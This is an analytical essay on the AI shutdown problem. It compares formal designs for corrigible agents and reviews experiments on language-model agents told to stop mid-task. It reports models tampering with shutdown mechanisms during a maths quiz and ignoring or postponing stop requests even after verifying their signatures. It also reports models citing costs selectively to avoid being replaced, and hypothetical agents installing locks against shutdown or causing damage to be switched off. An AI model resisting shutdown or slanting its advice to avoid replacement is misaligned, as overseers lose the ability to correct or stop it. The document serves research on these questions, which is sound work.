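Thornley calls this kind of behaviour "managing the news". He expects it to cause few problems, because the agent must commit itself in advance, which uses up resources. Once noon arrives, an agent without a lock has no reason to resist, even if it sees that the appointments are split. But a lock that prevents a stop at a bad moment may take few resources, and could look like a sensible safety feature. The agent would gain the same 3 by keeping the old booking system usable until the move was complete, so its choice depends on which option uses fewer resources. Designers can influence that choice by making locks require more resources.

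Thorstad objects that POST imposes a high safety tax, meaning it gives up too much performance for safety. His example is the agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays the end of the game. A neutral agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long game offers far more coins. Thorstad compares such an agent to a man who never pays his taxes because he reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer for not paying.

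Designers can avoid part of this loss, because Thornley allows them to define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. His rubbish-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic, since a collision would ruin its work without changing when the signal came. Similarly, if the lease on the clinic agent's server runs out while the appointments are split, the agent can pay for another hour. But it won't pay to delay the signal itself. Like a causally indifferent agent, it also won't go to any trouble to warn the manager just so that she stops it later.

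### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi takes a more direct approach. His agent's utility has five parts, which reward deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Each part has a weight, from α₁ for deferring down to α₅ for the task. The cost of stopping belongs to the task, so it has the smallest weight. One of the conditions on the weights is:

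α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

B is the largest possible gain or loss from the task. If B is 100, the weights could be 730 for deferring, 500 for the switch, 420 for truthfulness, 410 for low impact and 1 for the task. Deferring scores 1 and acting without permission scores −1, a weighted difference of 1,460. The most the agent could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task by bypassing the human is 840 + 410 + 200 = 1,450, so it defers whether stopping does damage of 5 or 100.

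The guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. If stopping could cause damage of 1,000, designers would need larger weights. Nayebi notes that they could also clip the values, but then the agent would treat a loss of 1,000 as if it were 100.

The harm can't affect whether this agent defers, but it can affect what the agent says. On the Monday, telling the manager about the split appointments raises the value of deferring from 6 to 7, so an agent that can't bypass her or lie to her still has a reason to speak. This reason comes only from the task part, because an agent that says nothing also gets the full score for truthfulness. The agent may also choose which truths to mention. Nayebi says the low-impact part blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes, so preventing such statements depends on how well that part works.

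The ranking can also keep an agent from preparing for shutdown. Because low impact ranks above the task, the agent may refuse to build a backup controller that would make shutdown safe, if building it would have too many other effects.

Besides caution, Nayebi's proof that his agent benefits the human over a longer task requires that the task's expected value, even at the worst moment, be at least B, the most any single step can be worth. The clinic does not meet this condition if the manager might stop the agent when the appointments are split.

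Benavoli and colleagues remove the need for a bound. If obeying a shutdown instruction adds 1,000 to an option's utility in their additive model, a task worth 1,001 outweighs it. To outweigh a task of any value, obedience must be worth infinitely more. Ordinary numbers can't express this because they have the Archimedean property, which means that for any number, some whole number is at least as large. Utilities without this property are called non-Archimedean.

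One such utility is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the agent obeys the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of the outcome. The agent compares the second numbers only when the first are equal. Stopping the clinic's agent on Monday gives (1, −30) and finishing the move gives (0, 10), so the agent stops, and it would still stop if −30 were −30 million. The first number depends on what the human has asked for. Benavoli and colleagues consider this rule simple to state but hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

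An agent that gives obedience absolute priority will accept a large loss to make obedience slightly more likely. Suppose the network agent has a 0.9999 chance of ending up off if it halts at once, and a 0.9998 chance if it first spends 40 minutes reconnecting the power line. If the first number in the pair is the probability of obeying, the agent halts at once, and 20,000 homes lose power for a 0.0001 increase in that probability. With finite weights like those in the previous example, the increase would be worth only about 0.15, compared with 20 for the blackout. Designers who want absolute priority therefore have to define obedience so that an approved wind-down counts in full.

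Incomplete preferences also appear in this paper, but they are the human's. She can't compare some options, and if she has to choose between them repeatedly, she may choose differently each time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look error-prone to an agent that assumes she can rank every option. This matters when a shutdown would itself do harm. A manager may be unable to say whether a chaotic morning is worse than a small risk to patients' privacy. If the agent mistakes her hesitation for error, it has less reason to defer to her, so Benavoli and colleagues want the agent to allow for options she can't compare.

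### Agents that want to be off

An agent could also have shutdown as its goal and do useful work as a means to it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend this idea in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). People control the switch and press it once the work is done. The agent never resists a press, and if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. Thornley doubts that such agents would be of much use.

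An agent whose goal is to be shut down has no reason to resist when stopping would cause harm, because its goal doesn't include that harm. For the same reason, it may cause harm to get itself shut down. Suppose a clinic's manager will switch the agent off that evening with probability 0.95 if it completes its assigned task, and with probability 0.99 if it deletes the day's appointments. The agent will delete the appointments because that makes shutdown more likely.

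A manager who takes the harm of stopping into account makes this worse. On the Sunday, when stopping does a harm of 5, she presses the switch if letting the agent continue would do more than 5. On the Monday, it would have to do more than 30. An agent that wants her to press therefore has to do or threaten more damage when stopping is more harmful. It could instead make stopping less harmful, for example by putting the appointments back, so that a smaller threat is enough, but this helps only if she takes that harm into account.

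Conitzer suggests that such an agent should shut down gracefully, which would mean including the damage in its goal. Suppose being off is worth 50 minus any damage. If the manager orders a halt while the appointments are split, obeying immediately does 30 in damage and is worth 20, while finishing the move before shutting down is worth 50. The agent has a reason to delay, so it is again weighing shutdown against harm.

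### Should an agent comply when stopping does serious harm?

On the Monday, the designs that put obedience first would let the manager split the clinic's appointments. The neutral agent would too, unless it had installed a lock. This leaves the question of whether we should want them to allow the split.

Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem lets the desirable behaviour vary with the circumstances. It requires an agent to shut down on request in circumstances C, not to try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. He drops the usual rule that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. For existential risk, he sets C to the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

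The case for unconditional compliance is that any exception requires the agent to judge whether it applies, and people press the button because they doubt the agent's judgement. An agent with a serious fault may sincerely believe that an exception applies. Thornley adds that simpler rules are easier to train, and a rule against resisting shutdown is not simple because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying her is not. This distinction is hard to draw when a stop would be harmful, since a warning about split appointments could be honest advice or a way to frighten the manager into leaving the agent on.

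These positions conflict less than they seem to, because C describes what designers must achieve and the agent doesn't have to apply it as a rule. An agent that always complies will comply in C, whatever C is. The drawback is the harm it does by stopping in other circumstances.

Thorstad thinks a sensible agent would often stop anyway. He compares such an agent to his dog, which drops unpleasant things it wants to eat when he tells it to. A shutdown request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that cares about people should become more worried when it receives one.

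The agent stops only if this evidence is strong enough to outweigh the harm of stopping. Suppose the clinic's agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the new software will expose patients' records, at a loss of 100, and otherwise expects finishing to be worth 10. Halting means a loss of 30. Finishing is then worse than halting only if the chance of exposure is above 36 per cent. A press of the off switch raises the chance that far only if the manager is about 57 times as likely to press when the records are at risk as when they aren't. If she also presses in 5 per cent of ordinary cases, because of an overheating laptop or a change of plan, she is at most 20 times as likely to press when the records are at risk, so the agent carries on. The more harm the agent expects from stopping, the stronger the evidence it needs, which is a problem if it has overestimated that harm.

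We can compare the two policies by asking how often the agent would have to be wrong for compliance to be better. Suppose an agent wants to refuse a stop because it forecasts harm. If it is right, stopping is worse than carrying on by 30. If it is wrong, stopping is better by L. Compliance has the higher expected value when the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds 30 / (30 + L):

| Loss from carrying on if the agent is wrong (L) | Compliance is better if the chance of error exceeds |
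|---|---|
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% |

As with false alarms, designers have to estimate this chance themselves, for cases in which somebody has pressed the button. An exception might be reasonable for a well-tested agent that handles a clinic's appointments. Designers would need extraordinary confidence to justify letting an agent decide if it could do enormous damage, unless stopping it would do similar harm.

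An exception to compliance can also change how the agent behaves before anyone presses the off switch. Suppose the agent may refuse to stop whenever halting would do more than 20 units of harm, and being off would reduce its own payoff by 10. If halting would currently do 15 units of harm and the agent can raise that to 21 by giving up 1 unit of its own payoff, it gains by doing so whenever it thinks a press is more than 10 per cent likely. If the agent had to comply unconditionally, raising the harm would help it only if that deterred the person from pressing.

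If an agent complies unconditionally, anyone who reaches the button can do harm. An intruder could stop a surgical robot in the middle of an operation. Designers can limit shutdown to people with the right key and still have the agent obey them regardless of harm, since checking a key doesn't require a forecast. They can also handle some harmful moments without a forecast. A simple circuit could hold back the stop signal until a standby surgeon has taken over the instruments. This is still an exception, but the circuit applies it, so a fault in the agent's reasoning can't extend it to other cases.

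A circuit like this works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. For other dangers, designers must decide in advance whether to trust the agent's forecast, and Thornley and Thorstad disagree about how far wrong an agent is likely to be. Thornley argues that designers may fail to give agents the right goals and can't check whether they have succeeded. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from causing an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His dog doesn't always obey him, he writes, "but he will not eat me". Most agents may well be like the dog, but at the bottom of the table, more than 999 in every 1,000 agents that refuse to stop would have to be.

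## How language-model agents respond to being stopped mid-task

An agent in the off-switch game keeps people away from the switch when it expects their presses to do more harm than good. A language-model agent that carries on after being told to stop might have the same reason, but there are at least two other possibilities. It may just be trying to complete its user's task, or it may doubt that the order is genuine. Only the first reason involves h, the loss from stopping, and the tests of 2025 and 2026 are much better at detecting the other two.

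### Shutdown during a maths quiz

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the researchers told each model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway, generally by interfering with the shutdown mechanism.

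Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Perez gives a maximum of 97 per cent, from more than 100,000 runs in total. Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt added that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction was given priority over "literally any other instruction".

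A model that stops halfway through a quiz leaves its user with some unsolved problems, but she would also have had those if the model had never started. So h is 0, and these models weren't responding to a harm they had correctly foreseen. Thorstad similarly argues that the models had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt their task.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, built their own version of the quiz at Google DeepMind and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro as it worked. They used a stricter measure, under which the model complied only if its very next action was to run the command that would shut it down. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

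| Version of the quiz | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

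In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning included a need to finish the task or at least to avoid losing its progress. Losing answers that nobody has received only takes away the benefit of finishing and doesn't make the user worse off than before, even though the reasoning sounds like concern about the harm of stopping.

The last row shows that the model did not object to shutdown once its work was done. We can't infer from this how it would respond to a harmful stop, because by then no work was left unfinished. In the fourth row, only the model has more to lose from being stopped.

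Some of the non-compliance came from doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This doubt appeared in 33 per cent of the model's non-compliant runs in the first version and 89 per cent in the second.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. A reader commented on their post that the model may well have seen that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but given explicit instructions more weight. If so, a clear instruction outweighs finishing a maths quiz, but we don't know whether it would outweigh a forecast of serious harm.

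### Requests inserted into recorded work

*ShutdownMod* uses more realistic tasks. It cuts off a recording of an agent at work, adds a shutdown request and gives it to a model. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask a controller to check the digital signature that shows who sent the request. The model can't interfere with the shutdown mechanism, and the controller blocks any further work it attempts.

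The recordings come from two standard sets of tests, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real programmers' sessions with coding agents. Combining 50 recordings from each source with six requests, ten cut-off points and seven models gives 63,000 trials. The models are DeepSeek V4 Pro, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B.

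Overall, the models were non-compliant in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Qwen had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with a usable label, the agent agreed to stop but mistakenly used the command for postponing.

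The rates also depended on the request:

| Request | Reason it gives for stopping | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop | None | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Managerial intervention | A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Production incident | A live system is down and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | None, only a signal from a scheduler | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
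| Task cancellation | The team no longer wants the work | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Token-budget warning | The agent has used 95% of its budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Task cancellation had the lowest rate in all three settings. We would expect this if agents carry on in order to complete the task, because a cancelled task isn't worth completing. But the request also says that nobody will use the agent's changes, so leaving them half-finished does no harm. The result therefore also fits the explanation that agents carry on to avoid the harm of half-finished changes.

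An agent that weighs harm should be more likely to stop when the request mentions a production incident, since carrying on might delay an urgent repair. On Terminal-Bench, however, agents were more than three times as likely to ignore this request as a direct instruction to stop.

The timing of the stop requests is weak evidence about harm. If agents carried on because half-finished work is dangerous, non-compliance should peak in the middle of a task. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5 per cent just after the midpoint and fell to 1.9 per cent in the last tenth. On SWE-bench it rose unevenly from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. But the midpoint of a recording isn't necessarily a dangerous moment to stop, and nobody measured the state of the work.

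### Why incidents and schedules drew different replies

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 per cent called the request suspicious, 22.0 per cent put the task first and 5.4 per cent said the work was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason at all. The contrast between incidents and scheduled shutdowns is especially sharp:

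| Setting | Doubted an incident | Doubted a scheduled shutdown | Put the task before an incident | Put the task before a scheduled shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 22% | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| Terminal-Bench | 71% | 23% | 5% | 48% |
| SWE-chat | 41% | 3% | 29% | 70% |

The wording is a plausible explanation for the difference, though *ShutdownMod* doesn't test the cause. The incident message interrupts unrelated work with a reference number, an emergency elsewhere and a demand to drop everything. An attacker trying to hijack the agent might write something very similar. The scheduled shutdown is one routine line, with no backstory for the agent to doubt. It also gives no reason for stopping that the agent could weigh against its task, so an agent that carries on has little to mention except the task.

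Some indirect evidence supports this. Two other AI models rated how much the SWE-chat transcripts looked like tests. Of the six groups of transcripts, those with incidents scored highest, at 0.89 out of 1, and those with scheduled shutdowns scored lowest, at 0.70. The transcripts also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The mix of models also matters. Judging by each model's rate, Qwen produced about three fifths of the non-compliant replies to incidents on Terminal-Bench, but just over a third of the non-compliant replies to scheduled shutdowns. Most of the replies that called a request suspicious came from Qwen.

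Suspicion of shutdown requests can be useful when the requests are fake. In a further experiment without signatures, *ShutdownMod* planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none.

A signature check should let an agent obey genuine requests and ignore fakes, but its effect is hard to measure. *ShutdownMod* reports that Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 11.7 per cent with the check and 47.5 per cent without it. However, the 11.7 per cent figure leaves out empty and malformed replies, while the 47.5 per cent figure counts every reply that didn't register a stop. If we count every failure to stop in both cases, the rate without the check is higher for Qwen (47.5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent with it) and Fable 5 (23 compared with 6), but lower for DeepSeek (6.7 compared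 with 28.5).

In some cases, an agent checked the signature, received confirmation and still didn't stop, which doubt about the sender can't easily explain. These cases made up 61 per cent of non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In one, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished fix was still "unsubmitted".

### How far to trust the stated reasons

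The labels don't show whether some of these agents were trying to prevent harm. The model that sorted the replies answered eight questions about each one, but none was about whether the agent expected stopping to do damage. It would probably have put a reply that warned about a half-converted database under "task comes first" or "other".

An agent's stated reason may not be its real one. Few of the Terminal-Bench agents that called a request suspicious used the signature check that would have shown whether it was genuine. Suspicion may not have been their real reason, or they may have thought the offer of a check was part of the trick.

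There is more direct evidence that models cite costs selectively. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered the same figures twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. Thirteen of the 23 reversed their advice in their own favour in more than 40 per cent of cases. As the current system, they often raised switching costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were the replacement.

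Switching costs can be a good reason to keep an old system, and a model with no role in the dispute often kept it when the improvement was small. But where the bias was strongest, that model's choices agreed closely with the replacement's advice and poorly with the current system's. Part of the effect may be role-play, since an instruction to put the company's interests first reduced one Qwen model's reversals from 77 to 48 per cent.

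A model can give consistent advice and still judge badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its advice in only 3.5 per cent of cases, but in a version of the test with real benchmark results, it often agreed to be replaced by weaker models.

If an agent says that stopping now would split a clinic's appointments between two systems, we should check the appointments. Researchers can likewise treat an agent's stated reasons as hypotheses. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested their model's stated worry about its unfinished task by changing the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and found that the resistance disappeared.

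### The comparison that is missing

A test of whether agents resist because of h would have to vary how much harm a stop does and hold everything else fixed. None of these studies does this, and a search found no others that do. Migliarini and colleagues come closest, with a version in which the current system is a known security risk. Reversals became more common in three of the six models and less common in the other three. But this version varies the harm from keeping a system, in a single decision about replacing it, rather than the harm from interrupting a task.

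A suitable test could use the clinic's agent. In both versions, the agent would be equally far through the move to the new booking software and would receive the same request to stop. In one version, the old system would still hold a full copy of the appointments, and in the other, the appointments would be split. Two further changes would help to separate the explanations:

| Change to the test | If the agent wants to finish | If it expects harm | If it doubts the request |
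|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping does more harm | No change | Complies less | No change |
| The manager says she knows about the harm | No change | Complies more | Little change |
| The agent receives proof of who sent the request | No change | No change | Complies more |

The second row follows from the off-switch game, in which an agent has no reason to bypass a manager who takes h into account and decides correctly. The test should also let the agent warn the manager, and record whether it then stops, continues the move, or only restores the appointments before stopping. The non-compliance rates in *ShutdownMod* don't distinguish between the last two.

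Because non-compliance is now rare, such a test would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 independent replies for each version, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. *ShutdownMod* collected up to 3,000 replies per model in each setting, but replies that share a recording aren't fully independent.

The agent would also have to believe the patients were real. The judges in *ShutdownMod* gave the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 for looking like tests. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave a separate set of genuine conversations. An agent that recognises a test has no reason to expect a stop to hurt anyone, so recorded sessions from real workplaces would be a better starting point.
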